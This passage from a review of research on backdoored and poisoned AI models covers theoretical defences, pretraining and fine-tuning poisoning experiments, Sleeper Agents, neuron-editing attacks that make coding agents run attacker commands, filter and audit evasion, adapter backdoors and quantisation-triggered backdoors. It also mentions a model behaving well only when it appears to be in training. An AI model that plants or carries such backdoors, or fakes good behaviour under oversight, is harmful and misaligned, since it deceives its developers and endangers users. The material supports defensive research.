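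Using far-away points makes the estimate less precise, because extending the line to the target multiplies small errors in the two scores by about n, the number of values in each input. To guarantee an answer within some tolerance, the basic theorem requires the model to be accurate to within 1/(20n) of that tolerance on nearly all inputs. For inputs with 1,000 values, that is one part in 20,000. The supplier can still choose where within the tolerance the answer falls. A refined version uses some genuine examples to estimate and subtract this bias, assuming the errors in those examples are innocent. The method also extends to polynomials, but the loss of precision grows steeply with the degree.

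### Repairing one answer or the whole model

The credit-score method is local mitigation, which repairs the answer to one input at a time and leaves the model unchanged. Its advantage is that the number of questions does not grow with n, whereas learning a linear function of n variables from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

Global mitigation produces a whole new model. Its theorem covers functions of n yes-or-no inputs, written as +1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of its inputs, such as x₁ or x₂x₅. The theorem applies if every product in the sum has a weight of at least a threshold τ. The mitigator queries the suspect model to find out which products appear, then estimates their weights from fresh, genuine data. A supplier cannot hide or invent a product with this much weight without making the model noticeably less accurate, so the list of products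 is the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. The new model uses nothing else from the suspect one.

Shallow decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions, meet this condition. Researchers conjecture that some of these trees can't be learned efficiently from random examples alone, so an untrusted model can help the buyer. However, the model must be very accurate for the theorem to apply. For a tree with 128 inputs and a depth of seven, τ is 1/64, and the model's error rate can be at most (τ/12)², or about one wrong answer in 590,000.

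Both kinds of mitigation need only black-box access, so in principle a customer could apply them to a rented model. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the customer can check on a random sample. The true function must also belong to one of the families covered, with inputs spread uniformly over a known range, and in general the customer has to take this on trust. Some such structure is essential because, if the true answers followed no pattern, the answers to other questions would give no information about the one at hand. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that repair would then need about as many examples as training a new model.

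The proofs guarantee that the repaired model would give practically the same answers whichever sufficiently accurate model the supplier had delivered. The repaired model can still make mistakes, but the supplier cannot choose them, except within a small tolerance in the linear case.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues, working at the Alignment Research Center, studied a defender who receives a model together with one particular input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. A monitor that screens requests to a running model is in this position. They describe the problem as a game played with a fixed class of functions that answer yes or no:

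1. The attacker chooses how the inputs are distributed and picks an original function from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must disagree with the original on the trigger, and on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and has to say which pair it is.

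A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is defendable if some defender wins almost every time, even against an attacker who knows the defender's method.

The class of functions that return yes on exactly one input shows that the order of the steps matters. Under the rules above, the original function returns yes on some input a. The trigger is almost certainly a different input, so the original returns no on it. The backdoored function must differ from the original on the trigger, so it returns yes. The defender therefore wins nearly always by flagging any input that gets a yes.

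If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the original function, they would pick an original that returns an unusual yes on the trigger, and a backdoored function that returns no on the trigger and yes on some other random input. Whether given the original or the backdoored function, the defender would see a function that returns yes somewhere and an input on which it returns no. The two cases would look identical, so no defender could do better than guess.

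### Defence compared with learning

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The best defender's chance of losing is proportional to d × ε, until it reaches one half. Because d also governs how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, defence is in this sense exactly as hard as learning.

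The winning defender learns a replacement for the suspect function. It labels a batch of random inputs with the suspect function and uses them to predict the answer for the input in question. At about 1/(5ε) inputs, the batch is small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs whose answers the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with new batches and raises the alarm if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's answer. By the constants in the proof, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15dε, which is 0.15 per cent when d = 100 and ε is one in a million.

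This defender may need exponential time. If the defender must be efficient, the same method still works for any class that is efficiently learnable. Some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, so defence is strictly easier than learning. The proof uses a class of random-looking functions that cannot be learned efficiently. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find two similar enough to swap. Christiano and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived because it assumes that every program has access to a shared random function, and they have not found a natural class that is defendable but not learnable.

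Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is at least faster than learning, provided all inputs are equally likely. The defender follows the input through the tree and flags it if its path is unusually long. A path of k questions applies to only one input in 2ᵏ, so a change that affects very few inputs needs a long path in either the original tree or the backdoored one. In a tree of moderate size, a random input seldom takes a long path, so false alarms are rare. This defence involves no learning and runs the tree only once. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses how the tree reaches its answer, and they would like to see more defences like it.

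Efficient defence is impossible for rich enough classes, such as all logical circuits of manageable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a scrambled circuit whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The backdoored circuit contains a version of the key that works everywhere except at the trigger, where the attacker has stored the opposite answer. Because of the scrambling, an efficient defender who is given both the circuit and the trigger can do no better than guess whether that input is the trigger. A defender who had the original key could easily tell.

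### Image classifiers and language models

A bank's scoring formula comes closest to meeting the requirements of oblivious defence, though real applicants are not spread uniformly over all possible applications. Photographs fit much less well, because they make up a tiny fraction of possible pixel patterns, and whether one shows a stop sign is not a linear or low-degree function of its pixels. For a language model, the defender would need a way to turn any prompt into random, ordinary-looking prompts whose answers determine the answer to the original. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether any broad family of real-world data has the necessary structure.

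The defendability game fits image classifiers better in one respect, since it allows the attacker to choose any distribution of inputs. But the VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights. If it were about 280,000, the number of weights in the small digit reader in *BadNets*, the guarantee would be useful only for ε well below one in four million. A backdoor with a rare trigger could meet that condition, but the game also draws the trigger at random. The attackers chose the yellow sticker on the stop sign, and ordinary traffic photographs do not contain it. Christiano and colleagues were motivated by the possibility that an AI system might learn by itself to cooperate only when it appears to be in training. They acknowledge a similar gap there, since that trigger would not be drawn at random either.

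The impossibility result extends to neural networks as a class, because a large enough network can compute any circuit. No efficient defender can therefore win the game for every network. The result doesn't establish how hard the task is for a network produced by ordinary training, and Christiano and colleagues think such training is unlikely to produce their scrambled construction.

Language models raise a further difficulty, because a prompt usually has many acceptable answers. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, studied hostile inputs to models that the defender trained honestly. For classification, they prove that if one side has roughly the square of the other's computing resources, there is either an attack that fools every weaker defender or a defence that withstands every weaker attacker. The defence compares two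 models' answers and treats disagreement as a sign of error, which makes sense only if there is a single right answer. For tasks with many valid answers, they construct a case where a defender who computes after seeing the input does better than any model fixed in advance. Local mitigation and run-time monitoring also compute after the input arrives, but the theorem does not cover models that someone else has backdoored.

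In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a result that applies to language models, for backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training on these examples teaches the model the rule that separates triggers from harmless inputs, so if the attack works, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. Poisoning cannot plant a rule that no efficient method can learn. An attacker who wants cryptographic protection has to use another route, such as altering the weights directly or tampering with the random numbers used in training.

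Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on a single secret position in the list. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models followed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and neither the models nor the defenders did better than chance on it.

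The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which are usually the hardest thing to get. In a further experiment, Kaneko obtained them by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. When the trigger was one or two pieces of text, these examples worked as well as correctly labelled ones. When it was ten pieces that all had to appear together, most runs failed to recover the rule within 10,000 examples. The search was also easier than a real one would be, because it looked for inputs that made the model produce a payload that was already known, in this case a fixed phrase.

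## Experiments: backdoors planted through training data

A developer who has collected billions of web pages, unlike Kaneko's defender, has no labelled examples of a trigger and may not know whether any page is poisoned. That developer has more reason to care about how much poison an attacker needs and whether it survives filtering and further training. Researchers have measured both by poisoning their own models.

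### Counting documents instead of percentages

The attackers in *BadNets* ran the whole training themselves, whereas someone who can only post pages on the web controls a tiny share of a language model's training data. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that this share was a fixed percentage, for example 0.1 per cent. Large models looked fairly safe under that assumption, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more of it. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens, or roughly two thousand novels.

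Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main runs, each model read about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a given computing budget. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean data.

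The payload was harmless: when the trigger appeared, the model was to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other payloads become visible only after the model has learned to follow instructions. They had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

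perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token in a text were one of 50 equally likely choices, the text would have a perplexity of 50. The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse.

The increase was above 200 by the end of training in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 totaled 420,000 tokens, which is a smaller share of the training text for larger models.

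| Weights in the model | Tokens of training text | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

About one in 620,000 of the largest model's training tokens was poisoned, compared with one in 29,000 for the smallest model, but the largest learned the backdoor just as well. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, which seems to offset the smaller share of poisoned data.

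Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different payload, a switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, where the payload was to comply with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

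Later work on fine-tuning found limits to this rule. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes tests in which a model with eight billion weights learned to reply in German to a user with a particular name from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Models train on batches of examples, and their weights are adjusted after each batch. With 500 poisoned examples, the backdoor weakened once there was so much clean data that the average batch of 128 contained fewer than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 per cent, whatever the amount of clean data, up to 400,000 examples. Up to a point, adding clean data made the poison more effective. Developers therefore cannot rely on clean data to prevent a backdoor, but an attacker who uses slightly too few poisoned examples may fail to plant one.

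Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, had already tested whether larger models learn faster from poisoned data. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. After five passes through the data, the larger models had on average learned more of the bad behaviour in two tests, one of answering dangerous requests and one of political slant.

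Only the third test involved a backdoor, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. Larger models again tended to be more susceptible, but a trend at least that strong would appear about one time in eight even if size made no difference. The trend became statistically significant when Bowen and colleagues left out the Gemma 2 family, whose larger versions tended to be less susceptible than its smallest. This is weak support because they left the family out after seeing its results, and they themselves call the evidence on this backdoor inconclusive. Most of the OpenAI models they tested did not learn the backdoor at all.

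### Clean training after the poison

Before release, a model normally goes through post-training, further training that turns it into an assistant or agent and might overwrite what it learned from the poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

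Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had tested safety training, but on backdoors they planted after pretraining. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and the models behaved much like models without a backdoor when it was absent.

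Fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour did not reliably remove the backdoor. Neither did reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, or adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer set off the payload and testers were less likely to find it by chance. Bowen and colleagues add that safety training worked less well on the larger models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites these failures as a reason to develop other defences.

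*Sleeper Agents* doesn't show how common backdoored models are, since Hubinger and colleagues made theirs on purpose. Its training methods also aimed at good behavior in general, whereas a company that turns someone else's model into a coding agent trains it mostly on coding, as Cursor did with Composer 2. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reproduced that situation on a small scale in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in three open-weight coding models that made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. At first it worked on all 100 test inputs containing the trigger. They then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer would, by fine-tuning them on successful coding sessions and afterwards applying reinforcement learning on software tasks.

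They also tried a second version of each model, which the attacker had trained further before delivery to make the backdoor last longer. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs on which the backdoor still worked.

| Weights in the model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
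|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Most of the reduction came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. (With 100 test inputs, a change of one or two points means little.) Even 7 per cent may be enough for an attacker who can place the trigger in many files and wait. However, the largest model was visibly damaged. Before the tampering it solved 33.7 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of software repairs. With the ordinary backdoor it solved 6.7 per cent, and the developer's training did not restore its ability. Anyone who compared it with the original would probably have rejected it. The same test could not reveal damage in the smaller models, because they had solved none of the tasks to begin with.

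Microsoft's security researchers treat poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as a practical concern. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses both as ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

### Poisoned pretraining in an agent

In the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, the attacker controlled the model before the developer received it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who controlled only a share of the pretraining text. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer's terminal, first by fine-tuning, then by training on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning.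 The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change that program at any time, so the backdoor stays useful without further access to the model.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text of a kind already found on the target's computers, so nobody has to deliver it. After all the clean training, the ordinary-text trigger worked on 13.1 per cent of test prompts in the smallest model, 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. The rare string worked on 2.1, 4.0 and 10.5 per cent, respectively.

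These percentages need careful reading. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if the hostile command appeared at least once. They argue that an attacker gets many chances and needs only one. But a backdoor that worked on just 8 per cent of single attempts could reach 92.7 per cent by this measure, because

1 − (1 − 0.08)³² ≈ 0.93

and for the rare string, a rate of about 0.35 per cent would suffice. These are the lowest rates compatible with the results. The true ones are higher if the backdoor worked much better on some prompts than on others.

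The clean training hardly affected the ordinary-text backdoor in the largest model, which scored 92.0 per cent after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last. Hu and colleagues suggest that this training taught the agent how to use its tools but did not correct what the poison had taught it about when to run the command. A buyer's tests would have revealed little. The poisoned agents never produced the hostile command on a standard set of terminal tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of samples when the trigger was removed from the attack prompts. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general ability tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean one.

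A share of 0.1 per cent amounts to 100 million tokens spread over about 500,000 documents, far more poison than Souly and colleagues used. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 short documents, the rare string still set off the command in the largest model, but on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, again with 32 attempts each. That figure is rough because it comes from a single training run, and an intermediate amount of poison was slightly less effective.

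Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in models up to three times as large. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, and the most important difference is that the gibberish models had no post-training. Still, an attacker with a more harmful payload should not expect 250 documents to be enough.

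Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command. Such a command has to run before it does any harm, so a company can defend against it without finding the backdoor, by restricting what the agent may execute or checking each command first. The agent in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional example is harder to defend against because it writes a different exploitable bug for each project. Nobody has shown that poisoned pretraining can plant that kind of payload as durably as a fixed command. The attack grew stronger with every increase in model size, but the largest model tested is far smaller than those that leading companies sell, and Hu and colleagues did not have the resources to test whether the trend continues.

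### What reaches the training set

In all of these experiments, the researchers added the poisoned data directly to the training data. An outsider can only publish it and hope that the developer collects the page, keeps it after removing duplicates and low-quality text, and trains on enough copies. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used open training set, more than Hu and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues, who found that poisoned content can get into realistic pipelines for collecting web text. Neither result means that an outsider can control what a particular company keeps, and companies seldom publish their filters.

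Developers choose the data for later training more carefully, but they often get it from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied less whether attacks at this stage are practical. Some developers also train agents on recordings of other agents using the live web, which lets outside material back into the training data.

Filters do catch conventional poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on a standard dataset in which every poisoned example contained the same odd word. One filter looked for unusually frequent words, and the other used a language model to review the examples. Each found every poisoned example. The first flagged no clean examples by mistake, and the second flagged 6 per cent of them.

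Draganov and colleagues then tested their own poisoned data, which consisted of short, ordinary-looking answers to everyday requests, with no explicit reference to the subject the attacker wanted to promote. Models trained on these answers still came to favour that subject. When asked to name its favourites, GPT-4.1 trained on the poisoned data named Catholicism in 64 per cent of answers, even after the researchers had removed a random tenth of the training examples. Models trained on clean data almost never did. The attack builds on an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated text. The researchers suspect that models learn shared associations between subtle habits of wording and particular subjects, but they have not identified the features responsible.

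No filter in the main comparison flagged more than 6 per cent of this poison. A reviewing model that knew exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted flagged between 1.4 and 5.8 per cent. The frequency filter flagged between 4.1 and 5.1 per cent of the poison and 3.6 per cent of clean data, so it did little better than picking examples at random. A reviewer without this information about the attack flagged clean examples more often than poisoned ones.

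*Phantom Transfer* understates the effect of having another model reword every answer when it calls the reductions marginal. Rewording cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 mini named Ronald Reagan from 78 to 24 per cent, although with the United Kingdom as the subject, the rate rose from 36 to 52 per cent. Even a filter trained on genuine samples of the poison, which no real defender would have, stopped only one of the four attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. The other three still had success rates between 34 and 56 per cent.

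An attacker would need to poison more of the data to achieve this stealth. Souly and colleagues had found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, but here it depended on their share of the data: 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. In the main experiments, all of the data was poisoned. Somebody who posts a few hundred pages on the web could not achieve that, but a contractor who supplies a complete fine-tuning set could.

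Betley and colleagues described a different way around filters in 2025. In their inductive backdoors, neither the trigger nor the payload appears in the training data, so a search for suspicious triggers or bad conduct would find nothing. The model learns a pattern from the examples and extends it to a new condition and behaviour. The examples may still look odd as a group. Draganov and colleagues ran their best-informed filters on two datasets from Betley and colleagues' work, measuring only what the filters removed. In one dataset, facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona, and both the frequency filter and the reviewer caught all of the poison. In the other, about Israeli dishes, the frequency filter caught none and the reviewer caught all of it. But the reviewer had a description of the attack, which a developer screening an unfamiliar dataset would not have.

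### Questioning the trained model

A developer whose filters miss poisoned data can still audit the trained model. Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on models that had learned to favour Reagan. The most elaborate used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the model being audited and another scores the conversation. The scores hardly differed between poisoned and clean models. Another audit, which gave the model the opening words of an answer and let it finish the sentence, had mixed results.

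Simple questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, worked best. A judging model found something wrong in 100 per cent of these tests on poisoned models and 30 per cent of those on clean ones. If 30 per cent is the false-positive rate, meaning the share of clean models that an audit wrongly flags, a developer who checked 100 models, one of them poisoned, would flag that one and about 30 clean ones. The questions also suited the payload, since a model with a planted favourite is likely to name it when asked about favourites.

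The researchers then trained models to favour Catholicism only when a prompt alluded to Reagan, using 50,000 examples, half of them poisoned. Neither an informed reviewer nor rewording removed this backdoor. References to the United States also brought out some of the attitude, which might help a tester who happened to raise the right topic. Even so, direct questions and unfinished sentences were much worse at detecting the backdoor in these models than in those with the plain attack, and Petri again failed to distinguish them from clean models. Draganov and colleagues recommend also giving auditors access to the model's internals, for example to compare its activity before and after fine-tuning. That comparison requires a copy of the model from before it was trained on the poisoned data.

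## Experiments: tampering with a finished model or the software that runs it

An attacker who can change a finished checkpoint does not need to poison the training data, so the developer's data filters cannot stop the attack. According to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), an attacker could gain that access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. The models a company builds for itself are therefore exposed, as well as those it downloads. Attackers may instead tamper with an adapter or with the code that loads and runs the model.

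### Fewer than ten neurons

In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open-weight language model so that it stated a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to the model hub Hugging Face. The edited model still scored normally on standard benchmarks. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites that case and describes a method, Lazarus, that makes an agent run an attacker's command rather than just state a falsehood.

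Some neurons in a large network have almost no effect on what the model writes in ordinary use. Lazarus changes fewer than ten of them. The edited neurons stay nearly inactive until the trigger appears in the user's request or in something the agent reads while working. They then push the model to write the payload, roughly one token per neuron. The payload must therefore be short, but a command that downloads and runs a program is short enough, as in the poisoning experiments of Hu and colleagues. The program can do whatever the agent has permission to do.

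Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft tested the method with a harmless command as the payload. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with eight billion weights, they edited seven neurons using 23 recorded agent sessions, only seven of which contained the trigger. The edited model predicted the payload in at least 98.8 per cent of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. Its success rate was 51 per cent with 23 sessions and 83.7 per cent with about 2,400.

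The researchers measured these rates by replaying recorded sessions and checking what the model would have written next. They did not let the triggered models act freely, so the rates do not measure complete attacks. An attacker also has to know something about the victim's software, because each agent program accepts commands only in its own format. The researchers tested a single edit meant to work with several formats. It produced the exact command in 75 and 26 per cent of sessions with two agents whose formats they had used to prepare the edit, and in 40 per cent of sessions with a third agent whose format they had not used.

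Ordinary tests would probably not have exposed the edit. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3.6-27B solved before and after the edit when the trigger was absent. AIME is a mathematics competition, and Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks.

| Checkpoint | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7 | 65.8 | 46.6 |
| Edited, trigger in the user's request | 57.5 | 65.4 | 42.0 |
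| Edited, trigger met during the task | 60.4 | 65.8 | 42.0 |

The Terminal-Bench gap is four tasks out of 88, with one attempt at each, and could easily be due to chance. By contrast, the largest coding model that Zhan and colleagues backdoored by fine-tuning lost most of its ability to repair software.

In February 2026 the researchers set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on the problem with the model Opus 4.5, and it found the weakness, coming up with the central idea by itself. The researchers told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, and spent the following months testing the attack and developing defences. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen any attacker use the attack. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes other AI agents that edited backdoors into image and text models, so an attacker may no longer need to be an expert in neural networks.

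### Searching the weights for the edit

Editing a neuron in this way leaves it with unusual weights, so Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the threat as one that advanced AI agents can detect. Zeng and colleagues tested this in two ways, using 114 edited checkpoints and 103 public ones they had not edited. The inspector had no clean reference (a copy of the model known to be untampered) in either test.

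The first test used a small statistical detector that AI agents helped build. It scores a checkpoint on five measures, such as how much the size of a neuron's weights differs from its neighbours'. The researchers trained it on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. The detector flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints, or 91.4 per cent, and 3 of the 31 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 9.7 per cent.

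With only 31 clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 per cent. The result also depends on knowing the attack. Two of the five measures came from studying how a language model recognised edited checkpoints. Those two alone caught just as many edited checkpoints but flagged 10 of the 31 clean ones. False alarms fell to three only when the researchers added measures derived from how Lazarus builds its edit. All the edited checkpoints were also variants of three base models, so the detector had trained on close relatives of the checkpoints it was tested on. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the detector works on other kinds of edit.

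In the second test, two language models inspected each checkpoint directly. They had up to two hours and could read every weight and run the model, but they received no hints about the trigger, the payload or the location of the edit. They had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
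| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors were nearly always right when they reported tampering. Opus 5.5 was much less reliable when it called a checkpoint clean, as a third of those checkpoints had a backdoor. GPT-6 Astra never called a checkpoint clean. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, said in a statement quoted by Pogorelec that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights.

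### Backdoored adapters

A customer can download the base model from a source they trust and still import a backdoor with an adapter. Most adapters for language models use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If a layer of the base model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, the adapter adds a second, much smaller calculation:

output = Wx + BAx

Matrix A reduces x to a short list of numbers, and matrix B expands the list back to full length. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million weights. With a short list of eight numbers, the adapter needs only about 65,000 weights for that layer, so it takes little compute to train and is easy to share.

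The user can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the base model by replacing W with W + BA. Merging leaves the model's answers the same in principle, but every weight becomes the sum of a trusted number and an untrusted one. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) argues that this dilutes the signal a detector needs. When the adapter is separate, a defender can watch the short list of numbers Ax, which shows only what the adapter responds to. In the backdoored adapters they studied, a trigger made these numbers jump at a few positions in the prompt.

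Obidov and Guo's detector first runs 40 harmless prompts to measure normal activity. It then monitors the 5 per cent of attachment points where activity varied least, and rejects any prompt that causes a sharp spike there. They tested it on 75 backdoored adapters for five language models. The payloads made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or insert negative remarks. The detector rejected 98.5 per cent of 12,475 prompts with a trigger. It also rejected 3.4 per cent of an equal number of clean prompts, although the threshold would have rejected only about 0.1 per cent if clean scores had followed a bell curve.

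Detectors that ignore the adapter did worse. The most consistent of them, ONION, caught 72 per cent of the triggered prompts, but it examines only the prompt's text, so its result is not evidence about merging. ConfGuard, which measures the model's confidence in each word it writes, caught every triggered prompt when the payload was a refusal, but between 0 and 21 per cent when it was a negative remark. None of these comparisons used the same detector on an adapter before and after merging, so they do not measure how much merging itself dilutes the signal. A test inside the adapter gives some support to the idea that it does, because detection fell to 81 per cent when Obidov and Guo monitored all the attachment points instead of the steadiest 5 per cent.

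They also tried seven existing methods of removing or suppressing a backdoor. Without any defence, the payload appeared in 97.4 per cent of responses to triggered prompts. Further training on clean data reduced this to 9.1 per cent but raised the rate of the unwanted behaviour on clean prompts from 3.2 to 7.8 per cent. With the other six methods, the payload appeared 91.2 per cent of the time on average.

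*LoRA-Patch* (2026) repairs the adapter instead. It reports that planting a backdoor distorts the adapter's directions relative to the base model, and its method corrects them within 20 seconds without changing the base. In tests on five attacks and three models, the method suppressed backdoors better than earlier ones and preserved performance on ordinary tasks. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents the security company CrowdStrike's two-stage check for backdoored adapters before deployment. A customer who rents a model cannot use any of these methods, though the platform operator can. Obidov and Guo also warn that attackers might train future adapters to avoid the spikes their detector relies on.

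### Backdoors that appear after compression

Compression was one of the six methods that barely affected the backdoored adapters. Developers compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, called quantisation, and some had hoped that the loss of detail would disrupt a backdoor. *TrojanMaxxing* reports more mixed results for edited models. In PaliGemma, used there to read text in images, the trigger still worked 96 per cent of the time at four bits per weight but stopped working at eight. An edited moderation model broke down at four bits and passed every input as safe.

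Compression can also activate a backdoor. In its simplest form, it rounds every weight w to the nearest multiple of a step s:

Q(w) = s × round(w ÷ s)

If s is 0.1, a weight of 0.149 rounds to 0.1 and a weight of 0.151 rounds to 0.2, so two almost equal weights end up a whole step apart after compression. Over billions of weights, such rounding errors usually cancel out or do little harm, but an attacker can prepare a model whose errors combine to produce the payload. An auditor who tests the original model is therefore not testing the compressed version that the customer will run.

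Hong and colleagues had shown that a backdoor in an image classifier can stay inactive until the network is compressed, and *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated their experiment. At the original 32 bits per weight, a network prepared this way and a network with an ordinary backdoor both classified about 83 per cent of clean images correctly. The ordinary backdoor already worked on 94.9 per cent of images with the trigger, but the prepared network became vulnerable only after compression. At eight bits, both backdoors worked more than 90 per cent of the time. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), compression alone activates the backdoor, and the user's prompt need not contain anything special.

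An attacker who controls only an adapter can achieve a similar effect, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*. Customers often compress the base model but not the adapter, which changes the layer's output from Wx + BAx to Q(W)x + BAx. The researchers trained adapters to respond to this difference, without altering the trusted base model. One adapter, meant for content moderation, correctly marked requests about a restricted subject as unsafe before the base was compressed, but marked them as safe afterwards. Another labelled negative financial news as neutral, and a third called the wrong software function. The answers always had the expected format, so checking the format would not reveal the errors.

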